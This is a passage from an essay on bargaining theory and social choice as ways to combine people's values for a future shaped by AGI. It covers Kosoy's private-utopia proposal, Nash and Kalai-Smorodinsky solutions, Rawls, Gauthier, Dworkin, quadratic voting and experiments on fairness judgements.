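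The commenter also asked what happens when minds divide, merge or contain smaller minds. Kosoy replied that only people alive when the system starts would be users, which excludes parts of a person's mind and anyone created later. She argued that the system can reliably identify only people who exist, and that the project needs only their consent. New people would matter as much as the users wanted them to. This determines who bargains, but gives the new people no protection of their own. Dai worried that users might fill their worlds with low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy agreed that this could happen and could be bad, but still preferred it to extinction.

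Dai also thought that private utopias might waste most of the universe. Dai roughly guessed that their value would be about halfway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If the smallest worthwhile future were worth 1 and the best were worth 10^30, private utopias would be worth 10^15, or a quadrillionth of the best. A utilitarian would find this almost as disappointing as extinction.

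Kosoy answered that few people, if any, are really utilitarians, and that the outcome has to be acceptable to the vast majority. If most people turned out to be utilitarians, the bargain would suit them. Dai was more concerned about people who don't yet know what they value and might conclude after long reflection that utilitarianism is right, while most other people never do.

The firewood example gives some reason to think the waste would be smaller than Dai feared. If most users want a pleasant world of limited size and don't care about distant galaxies, the Nash solution gives the galaxies to the users who do care about them, even if they are a tiny minority. Kosoy expected people to care little about what happens far away, though she thought they might pretend otherwise.

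### Does bargaining favour large groups?

Kosoy's critic feared that accommodating a few people with odd views would leave everybody else much worse off. Kosoy replied that the bargaining favours large groups over small ones, and the critic withdrew the point. But whether large groups are favoured depends on the bargaining rule and on how bad the outcome would be if the parties failed to agree.

Suppose a whole population has to choose between two options, and a share s of the people prefer the first. Winning is worth 1 to everyone, losing is worth L, and failure is worth 0. If losing is as bad as failure, the Nash solution gives the first option a probability of s, as with a random dictator. Otherwise the probability is

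(s(1 + L) − L)/(1 − L),

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range.

| Share of the population | Chance of winning if losing is as bad as failure | If losing is worth 0.5 | If losing is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The last column is the most realistic, because the disagreement point is everyone's death and losing an ordinary dispute is much better than that. If people bargained over one such dispute alone, the Nash solution would be close to majority rule. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give the first option a 50% chance in every cell, even if only one person preferred it. Kosoy's reply is therefore true of the Nash solution but not of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which she thought safer for unpopular people.

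She didn't want majorities to have more power than this. Her example was a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and want nobody to have it anywhere. Suppose a ban would cost 5% of people half of their gain over death. If it raised everyone else's gain by 2%, the Nash solution would be no ban, because the percentage losses would add up to more than the percentage gains. If it raised everyone else's gain by 5%, the Nash solution would be a 90% chance of a ban. Denosing would prevent the ban in both cases, because the majority's wish concerns other people's experiences.

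### Why merging can cost a group influence

A group's size helps it only if its members count as separate parties. Kalai showed in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) that giving a party more weight has the same effect as adding copies of it. So when members count separately, a group whose members all want the same outcome has a weight equal to its share of the population.

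Suppose instead that three people with linear utility divide 100 units and get nothing unless all three agree. Each gets 33.3 units. If two of them merge and bargain as one party, the two remaining parties get 50 units each, which leaves 25 for each member of the pair and 50 for the third person. John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can lose by joining forces in this way, a result known as the joint-bargaining paradox.

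Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, show that several ways of modelling such coalitions lead to the same weighted Nash solution. A total weight of 1 is divided equally among the coalitions, and each coalition's share is divided equally among its members. In the example, the two who merged get a quarter each and the outsider gets a half.

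A common explanation is that people who merge give up their separate "rights to talk". Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, tests this with a model in which coalitions get to make proposals in proportion to their size. In an example with three traders, two of them each get 1.135 by bargaining alone. Joining forces lowers this to 1.125 if the pair has only one right to talk, but raises it to 1.167 if both keep theirs.

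Those traders could also earn something without the third. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that under their solution merging never benefits those who merge when nothing is possible without everyone's consent, but that it can when smaller groups can gain something on their own. A bargain whose disagreement point is everyone's death is of the first kind.

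In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) show from a set of axioms that a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a fixed power α. The axioms allow α to be 0 or any positive number. If α = 0, size has no effect and the merged pair gets 50 units. The pair gets 58.6 units if α = 0.5 and 66.7 if α = 1.

A group's internal voting rule can matter more than its size. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed amount and must each ratify the deal by a supermajority. A group's total share doesn't depend on its size, but rises with the majority it requires. A group that is hard to satisfy gains for the same reason as Schelling's negotiators, who could point to a legislature that would reject any concession.

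Kosoy's proposal avoids the paradox by making every user a separate party. A bargain among equally weighted national governments would not avoid it, and citizens of large countries would have less influence than citizens of small ones. But if every individual is a separate party, people have a reason to increase their numbers. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) recounts Kalai's observation that a player can often get more under the Nash solution by pretending to be several players. A fixed list of users prevents this. One commenter on Dai's post preferred to combine people's values through money, because a person who splits into two doesn't become richer.

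### A minority that will not share power

A fixed list also excludes future generations. Suppose 90% of users want to bargain again later, with newly created people as equal parties, but the other 10% agree only if they keep their share of power forever. Kosoy's critic feared that after many rounds almost all power would belong to people who refuse to share it.

Kosoy replied that the 10% would keep 10% of the power, and that this was acceptable in exchange for their consent. She is right if all newcomers are willing to share. But if the sharers hand half of their power to newcomers in each generation, and a tenth of those newcomers refuse to share theirs, the sharers lose 5% of their power per generation. Their total falls from 90% to about 49% after 12 generations and 7% after 50.

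The outcome could be the same even if most people in every generation wanted to share power. Kosoy's second answer was that the bargain happens only once and settles everything, including any later rounds. The critic accepted this. If some arrangement would serve the 90% better and the 10% could still accept it, the users should reach it in the first bargain. For example, they could agree at the start that newcomers may take part only if they share power in turn.

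### Deep democracy

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, makes a broader proposal of the same kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. John thinks that people who can't align such a system with their own values, or think it wrong to do so, should aim for a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". Bargaining theory and quadratic voting are attempts at this ideal.

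John argues that such a process would prevent both dictatorship and the tyranny of the majority, and would take into account how many people care about something and how much they care. It would also hedge against moral error. If a few possible uses of resources are astronomically more valuable than all others, a process that gives every view some weight will probably devote some resources to them, while a single ruler might devote none.

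A commenter asked how this would help the 1% of people who care about wild animal suffering if 49% wanted to spread nature and the rest didn't mind. One reply recommended something like Nash bargaining, in which everyone scores each outcome from 1 to 10 and the outcome with the highest product of scores wins. If the two groups wanted exact opposites, the 1%'s scores should still reduce the spread of nature slightly.

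The scores in this version don't have that effect. The lowest score is 1, so losing is worth a tenth as much as winning. The formula for two options then gives a group no chance unless it makes up more than one eleventh of those who care, and the 1% are only a fiftieth of them. If the scale started at 0, they would get their way 2% of the time. The reply's other suggestions are more promising. The two groups could agree to spread nature without animals that can suffer, or the 1% could concede some other issue in return. Such trades are the reply's reason for preferring a single bargain covering all of people's values, though it also says this would be very hard to carry out.

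Another commenter had helped build a Nash bargain into a model of a moral parliament, and had found that the results depended heavily on the disagreement point. If the disagreement point was "no future at all", antinatalists were hard to bargain with. If it was each view spending its own share of a budget, there was often no compromise that all of them preferred. The commenter gave a numerical example with two worldviews, one that cares about suffering everywhere and one that cares only about suffering nearby.

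| Disagreement point | Gains from option 1 | Product | Gains from option 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 and 10 | 20 | 4 and 6 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

The first worldview prefers option 2 and gets it if failing to agree would leave the status quo in place. If failure would lead to the worst possible outcome, the second worldview gets the option it prefers, because it has far less to lose. The answer in the discussion was that a workable bargain would probably require sacrificing somebody's interests or some desirable property of the process.

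Powerful people may not want to join an equal bargain among eight billion people. Someone who controls a tenth of the world's power and values resources without limit might expect a 10% chance of winning everything in a struggle. The bargain would have to offer them a great deal to match that, even if the struggle destroyed half of what was at stake. One participant acknowledged that a takeover attempt could be worth the gamble for such people, though they would also risk being punished for trying.

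A critic also objected that deep democracy is good almost by definition until someone specifies a procedure, and that every actual procedure involves trade-offs. The critic added that ordinary trade already lets people give up what matters less to them for what matters more. Because trade gives the rich more influence, the critic suggested redistributing wealth as a possible alternative to setting up a central process.

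## Whether the extra influence is unfair, and rules that limit it

A party can follow every rule of the bargain and still get two thirds of a resource because it is insatiable, or get its way because it can tolerate failure. Whether the others can call the result unfair depends on why anyone should treat a bargain as fair.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, social contract theorists hold that a rule is justified because everyone in a society would agree to it, without any independent moral truth behind it. But what people would agree to depends on what they would have without an agreement. Another entry in the encyclopedia explains that these theories describe an initial situation, which can be more or less hostile, and to which people return if they make no contract. The philosophers David Gauthier and John Rawls disagree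 about what this situation should be like.

### Gauthier's rational bargain

In Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), morality is what everyone would accept in a rational bargain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- It is rational for people to pursue their own interests, whatever those are.
- If everyone does this directly, the outcome is often worse for all of them than some alternative.
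- Each person therefore does better by accepting limits and reliably keeping to them, because others will cooperate only with people who do.
- Limits that all rational bargainers would accept are impartial as well as rational, so they are just.

In Gauthier's version of the bargain, each party first claims the most they could get without making anyone worse off than at the start. Each then gives up some fraction of the gain they claimed, and the parties choose the agreement that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. With two parties, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The firewood seller would get 62 of the 100 loads, and the cabin owner would have no grounds for complaint.

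However, Gauthier doesn't allow bargainers to improve their starting positions by making others worse off than they would have been without any contact. In the dispute over the river, A could not use the threat to divert it, so A and B would get 50 units each instead of 65 and 35. But if A had another offer worth 40 units, A would still get 70, because that offer doesn't harm B.

One objection is that nobody has ever taken part in this bargain. I may have a reason to keep promises I made for my own benefit, but it is less clear why self-interest should bind me to promises I would have made in a situation I was never in. Gauthier answers that following the bargain's terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That will appeal to people who already value voluntary association, but the argument was supposed to work for people who don't.

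A more serious objection is that the ban on harming others may not protect people who have little to offer. If A would gain 10 units by cooperating with B and 12 by robbing B, A has no reason to bargain, and the ban protects only people A wants to cooperate with. Gauthier accepts that animals, future generations and people too disabled to contribute fall outside this kind of morality.

### Rawls's fair starting position

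Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people can reach fair terms only from a fair starting position. Nobody deserves their talents or the family they were born into, and much of people's bargaining power comes from such luck. If they bargain knowing their advantages, they will build those advantages into the rules.

One solution Rawls criticized came from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in 1955. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano in adjoining rooms, and each would most like to play while the other is silent. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. By Rawls's account, Braithwaite gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 he gave Luke, because Matthew has less to fear from a breakdown. The sibling who didn't mind losing the wood had the same advantage. Rawls objected that such an advantage has nothing to do with fairness.

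Rawls therefore imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, social position or values. They cannot hold out for better terms because they do not know which terms would be better for them.

Gauthier replies that the veil eventually lifts, and that people who then discover they could have done much better have no self-interested reason to keep the agreement. Rawls can answer that fairness was never supposed to be in everyone's interest, but he then gives up on persuading people who care only about their own interests.

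Equal ignorance also doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. Suppose again that B gets twice as much utility as A from the same income. John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being either person would maximise average utility, which gives A 20 units of income and B 80. Someone who wanted the worse-off person to have as much utility as possible would give A 80 and B 20. Rawls also focused on the worse-off, but measured how well off people were by goods such as income and liberties, not by utility. By that measure, A and B should get 50 units each, regardless of the disability that makes income less useful to A.

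A third proposal gives everyone a minimum and allows bargaining power to count above it. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, examine a version by the philosopher Michael Moehler. If someone couldn't meet their basic needs without an agreement, Moehler raises their fallback to the level that would meet those needs before applying the Nash solution. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, A's fallback is 40, B's is zero, and each needs 30 to live. The ordinary Nash solution gives A 70 and B 30. With B's fallback raised to 30, A gets 55 and B gets 45.

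Moehler argues that purely self-interested people would choose this rule, because anyone left without enough to live on has a reason to turn to violence. Messina and Wiens reply that the argument needs assumptions beyond ordinary self-interest. If fighting would leave each side with 30 units, for example, both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30, including 65–35 and 35–65, and neither would want to start a fight once such a division had become the custom. Self-interest therefore rules out the most unequal divisions but doesn't determine which of the others they would settle on.

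### Dworkin on expensive tastes

Rawls's objection applies most clearly to fallbacks and threats. Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) is more relevant to insatiability and to people who need a lot to be satisfied. Dworkin imagined Louis, who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes and then needs more money than other people to be equally happy. A society that made everyone equally happy would have to take money from the others and give it to Louis.

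Dworkin argued that Louis should pay for the champagne out of an ordinary share of resources, because justice requires equal shares and people are responsible for what they want. In his view, the fair measure of a person's share is what others give up for it.

G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that people do not choose all their tastes. Someone who has always loved an expensive food is unlucky that it is expensive, just as someone may be unlucky with their health, and Cohen thought egalitarians should compensate both kinds of bad luck. Dworkin answered that people usually endorse their own tastes and don't regard them as misfortunes. He made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treated like disabilities.

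Dworkin's argument counts against giving A two thirds of the firewood for being insatiable, since B has an equal claim to it. But B has little use for the last of the 50 loads in its equal share. If B could trade some of them to A for food, both would benefit, and A would have to give up food to get the extra wood. An equal starting share therefore need not be wasteful if there is something else to trade. With only firewood to divide, the equal split gives a slightly lower total on the 0-to-1 scale than the Nash solution.

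### Dahl and the intense minority

Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority cares far more than the majority. Suppose 51 people mildly prefer to keep a law that the other 49 find unbearable. The case for majority rule is that everyone's vote should count equally. The minority can reply that counting votes equally doesn't give equal consideration to how the decision affects each person.

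Dahl thought this reply had merit but doubted that a constitution could act on it. Nobody can observe how strongly people feel, only what they do. The usual protections for minorities also don't depend on intensity. If changing a law requires a two-thirds majority, any 34 people out of 100 can block the change, even if they hardly care, while 33 desperate people can't. The United States Senate gives extra weight to people who live in small states, however strongly or weakly they feel.

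The Nash solution can protect an intense minority even on a single issue, if its utilities reflect how people compare losing with failure. Suppose losing is as bad as failure for the minority, while losing would cost members of the majority only a tenth of their gain over failure. The minority, which would lose under the plain majority rule, then gets its way for certain if it makes up at least 10% of the population.

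But this depends on knowing those utilities, and a minority has an obvious reason to call every defeat a catastrophe. Treating a willingness to riot as evidence of sincerity would give influence to whoever made the most credible threats. Logrolling, in which groups trade votes on different issues, is a better test of sincerity because the minority has to give up something it wants.

### What people judge fair

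Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to choose the "best compromise" between three equally large groups. Each proposal would reduce the cost of medical visits, shorten waits or journeys, or lengthen people's lives. In one example, the figures are dollars saved per visit:

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product | Product if failure cost each group a further $50 |
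|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 | 262,701 |
| 2 | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1,162,851 |
| 3 | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 1,030,301 |

A utilitarian who adds up the savings chooses the second proposal. The Nash product, with zero savings as the disagreement point, favours the third.

In the main set of scenarios where the two rules disagreed, when people saw only the numbers, 54% of answers matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum. When charts illustrated the proposals, 67% to 76% matched the Nash product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. One chart showed the sums as areas, which should have helped the utilitarian choice, but most people who saw it still chose the Nash product. Each condition had 102 participants.

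People may have found the task confusing without charts. Even when both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% chose it, compared with the third expected from random guessing.

The result might also reflect a simple dislike of inequality. To test this, Moore and colleagues compared the Nash product with sums that subtract a penalty for inequality. Whatever the size of the penalty, people preferred the Nash product wherever the two rules disagreed. They also preferred it to making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

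These results support multiplying over adding, but they provide little evidence about bargaining power, because all three groups had the same disagreement point. They also don't show whether people would follow the Nash solution if failure were worse. In the table's last column, failure costs each group another $50, and the Nash product is then higher for the second proposal, which gives one group almost nothing.

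In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024) tested bargaining power directly in five experiments with 3,025 participants in the United States. In one scenario, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Some participants rated how appropriate it would be for Frank to ask Sam to go down, or for Sam to ask Frank, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate). Others judged a refusal to go down.

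Sam has more bargaining power because he has less to lose. In the last of the five experiments, one person instead had better alternatives, such as other business partners. The table gives the average ratings. (In the rows about alternatives, they combine five kinds of moral judgement.)

| Source of bargaining power | Action | Rating for the stronger person | Rating for the weaker person |
|---|---|---|---|
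| Mostly less at stake | Asking the other to do the task | 60 | 42 |
| Mostly less at stake | Refusing to do it | 53 | 32 |
| Better alternatives | Asking the other to do the task | 55 | 52 |
| Better alternatives | Refusing to do it | 41 | 32 |

People were thus more lenient towards the stronger person, though they hardly distinguished between the two when one with better alternatives merely asked. The size of the advantage made almost no difference. Participants rated Frank's refusal at about 30 whether he had lost a bracelet, a gold chain or a wedding ring.

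This result is awkward for the view that caring more entitles a person to better terms. Participants thought that Frank should do more of the work because he cares much more about what is in the well. They may have reasoned about bargaining power, or used a simpler principle, that whoever benefits most should contribute most. Le Pargneux and Cushman think this principle could be a shortcut for predicting what people would agree to. They also warn that such judgements may help inequality persist, since people in strong bargaining positions are often already better off.

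In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) later asked outsiders for the morally best split of a fixed amount instead of a rating. When two people had to negotiate, with a take-it-or-leave-it offer or the option of trading with someone else, the outsiders overwhelmingly favoured the person in the stronger position. Bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money was a donation, the outsiders favoured an equal split or gave more to the disadvantaged person.

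A preprint with almost the same title, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports this pattern among 887 participants. *Hard bargains and even splits* finds it again with 6,304 participants in nine countries, so it is not limited to Americans. These studies measure what people judge fair, which may differ from what is fair.

An arbitrator who combines people's preferences into one objective has to decide whether the task is more like a negotiation or more like a donor handing out money. If the parties could really refuse and go elsewhere, the negotiation studies seem relevant. If nobody can leave and the disagreement point is just an assumption in a calculation, the arbitrator is handing out influence much as a donor hands out money, and participants thought that a bargaining advantage should not count when a donor decides.

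### Equal budgets

One way to limit extra influence is to give everyone the same budget and let them buy what they want. Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who divide an island's resources by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. At the end, nobody prefers anyone else's purchases to their own, because they could have bought those instead.

This also works for decisions if people can buy chances of winning them. Suppose A and B each have 100 points to spend on the two yes/no issues. A values winning the first issue at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, while B values them at 0.8 and 0.2. If the first issue costs 160 points and the second costs 40, A spends everything on a 62.5% chance of winning the first. B spends 60 points on the remaining 37.5% chance and 40 on a certain win on the second.

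This is the Nash solution when failure gives both parties zero. If each item's price is its value to its buyer divided by that buyer's total utility, each person's purchases cost 1 in total, so the Nash solution is what people with equal budgets could afford. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved the general result in 1959. It holds when utilities double if people get twice as much of everything.

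The firewood example doesn't meet that condition, because doubling B's wood less than doubles B's utility. If A and B have equal budgets and nothing else to buy, each gets 50 loads, so A gains nothing from being insatiable.

Equal budgets also remove the advantage of having little to lose, because nobody's budget depends on their fallback. The ten siblings could each decide what happens to a tenth of the wood, so the one who wanted to leave it standing would save 10% instead of all of it. Refusing to compromise doesn't help either. If a party has no use for fewer than 80 of the 100 units, its budget still entitles it to only 50 units or, if the parties allow lotteries, a 62.5% chance of 80.

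When fallbacks are real, ignoring them can prevent a deal that could have benefited both parties. If A can get 60 units elsewhere and an equal budget buys only 50, A will leave and B will get nothing.

Equal budgets also do not account for some differences in need. As under the Nash solution, the wheelchair user who needs both the flat and the parking space gets only the parking space, because the neighbour can spend everything on the flat. Doubling the wheelchair user's budget raises their chance of getting the flat to only one third, and no budget makes it certain, because the neighbour can always buy some chance of getting it.

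Dworkin proposed to compensate disabled people with the amount of insurance that people would, on average, have bought if they had equal money and did not know their own risks. Someone then has to estimate this amount and decide how to distinguish disabilities from expensive tastes.

### Quadratic voting

When thousands of people will benefit from a shared decision, each would rather let someone else pay for it, so they can't easily buy it in pieces. Quadratic voting deals with this by letting people buy votes at a total cost equal to the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9.

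Suppose again that A would pay $30 to have a street closed to cars, while B and C would pay $10 and $15 to keep it open. Each believes that one more vote improves their chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so a vote is worth $6 to A, $2 to B and $3 to C. A's third vote costs $5 and the fourth would cost $7, so A stops at three. More generally, the price of a little more voting power is twice the number of votes someone already has. People stop buying when

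2 × votes = 0.2 × value, so votes = 0.1 × value.

With fractions of votes allowed, A buys 3, B buys 1 and C buys 1.5. The street closes by 3 votes to 2.5, and adding up the dollar values would give the same result.

Other prices don't produce this proportion. If every vote cost $1, all three would keep buying as long as each additional vote had the same effect. If the cost were the cube of the number of votes, A would buy 1.4, B 0.8 and C 1, so A would lose because strong preferences would count for too little.

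The proportion also depends on people sharing the same belief about how much a vote matters. That isn't very plausible for three neighbours, but is more reasonable in a large population. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl showed in 2018 that, under certain assumptions about how people's values vary, the expected waste from wrong decisions becomes small in large groups.

Since people pay for votes in dollars, their votes reflect wealth as well as intensity. If A were poorer and could spare only $12 for the street closure, A would buy 1.2 votes and lose, even though A cared about it just as much.

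To avoid this, organisers can give everyone the same number of credits, which can be spent only on votes. If votes are equally likely to matter on two issues, someone with 100 credits who values the issues at 0.9 and 0.1 would cast 9.9 votes on the first and 1.1 on the second. Someone who values them equally would cast 7.1 on each. The first person would therefore win the first issue and lose the second.

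These votes are proportional to the weights we would get by giving everyone's utilities the same variance over all combinations of results, so they favour single-minded people in the same way. Someone who cares about only one issue can cast 10 votes on it, while someone who cares equally about 100 issues can cast just one on each, so one single-minded voter outvotes nine of the others. Spending credits on one issue leaves fewer for the rest, but that doesn't deter a fanatic who has no interest in anything else.

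Quadratic voting ignores fallbacks, and nobody can veto the result, so a party gains nothing by tolerating failure or refusing to compromise. But it gives losers little protection. If one person values two issues at 0.9 and 0.1, and another values them at 0.8 and 0.2, the first person wins the first issue by 9.9 votes to 9.7. The second person wins only the other issue and gets a utility of 0.2, compared with 0.5 under the Nash solution.

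Each extra vote takes more credits than the last, which also gives people a reason to split their votes. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten friends can cast one each for a total of ten credits. Someone who can persuade friends to vote on their behalf, or register several times, gets extra influence for few credits, so the organisers need to check identities and discourage vote trading.

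### Leaving out hostile preferences

Neither budgets nor quadratic prices restrict what people can spend their points on, so a thousand people who want to hurt one person can use theirs to do so. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, which doesn't require helping them to harm others.

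The effect can be large. When 999 people mildly wanted to see X suffer, the Nash solution left X with a tenth of the utility of a private utopia. Without those preferences, X would get the full utility of the private utopia, because punishing X would benefit nobody.

Dworkin gave a different reason in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished people's personal preferences, about what they themselves will have or do, from external preferences, about what others will have or do. Suppose 30 people want a swimming pool, 40 want a theatre, and 30 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. The theatre wins by 40 to 30 on personal preferences alone, but the pool wins by 60 to 40 if the admirers' external preferences also count. Dworkin objected that the swimmers' wishes then count twice, once because they want to swim and again because other people approve of swimmers.

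The two exclusions give different results when people wish others well. If the neighbour who wants the flat gets half as much utility from the wheelchair user having it as from having it themselves, the Nash solution gives it to the wheelchair user for certain. Harsanyi would keep this sympathy, but Dworkin's rule removes it along with hostility, so the result is a coin toss again.

Harsanyi's rule requires someone to judge people's motives. A person who wants high earners to pay more tax may be envious or have a view about justice. A majority that wants to ban a sexual practice may sincerely believe that the ban would benefit everyone. A judge who accepts sincere moral convictions will let many harmful preferences count, while one who rejects them will be using their own morality to decide whose preferences count.

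Dworkin's rule doesn't require judging motives, but someone still has to decide which preferences are about a person's own life. The sibling who wants the wood left standing may want to walk there, or may think that nobody should profit from felling trees. Dworkin recognised that the two kinds of preference can be hard to separate. For example, a white student may want white classmates to feel comfortable, but would be unlikely to want this without prejudice against others. Kosoy's denosing has a similar difficulty when one person's experiences include someone else's.

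Excluding hostile preferences doesn't affect the other sources of influence. The firewood seller still gets more for being insatiable, and someone who can live without a deal still gets better terms. The exclusion can also undermine the original reason for bargaining, which was that nobody should end up worse off by their own standards than without a deal. If the agreement ignores some of a person's preferences, that person may prefer no deal when all their preferences are counted, and would then have no self-interested reason to accept the agreement.
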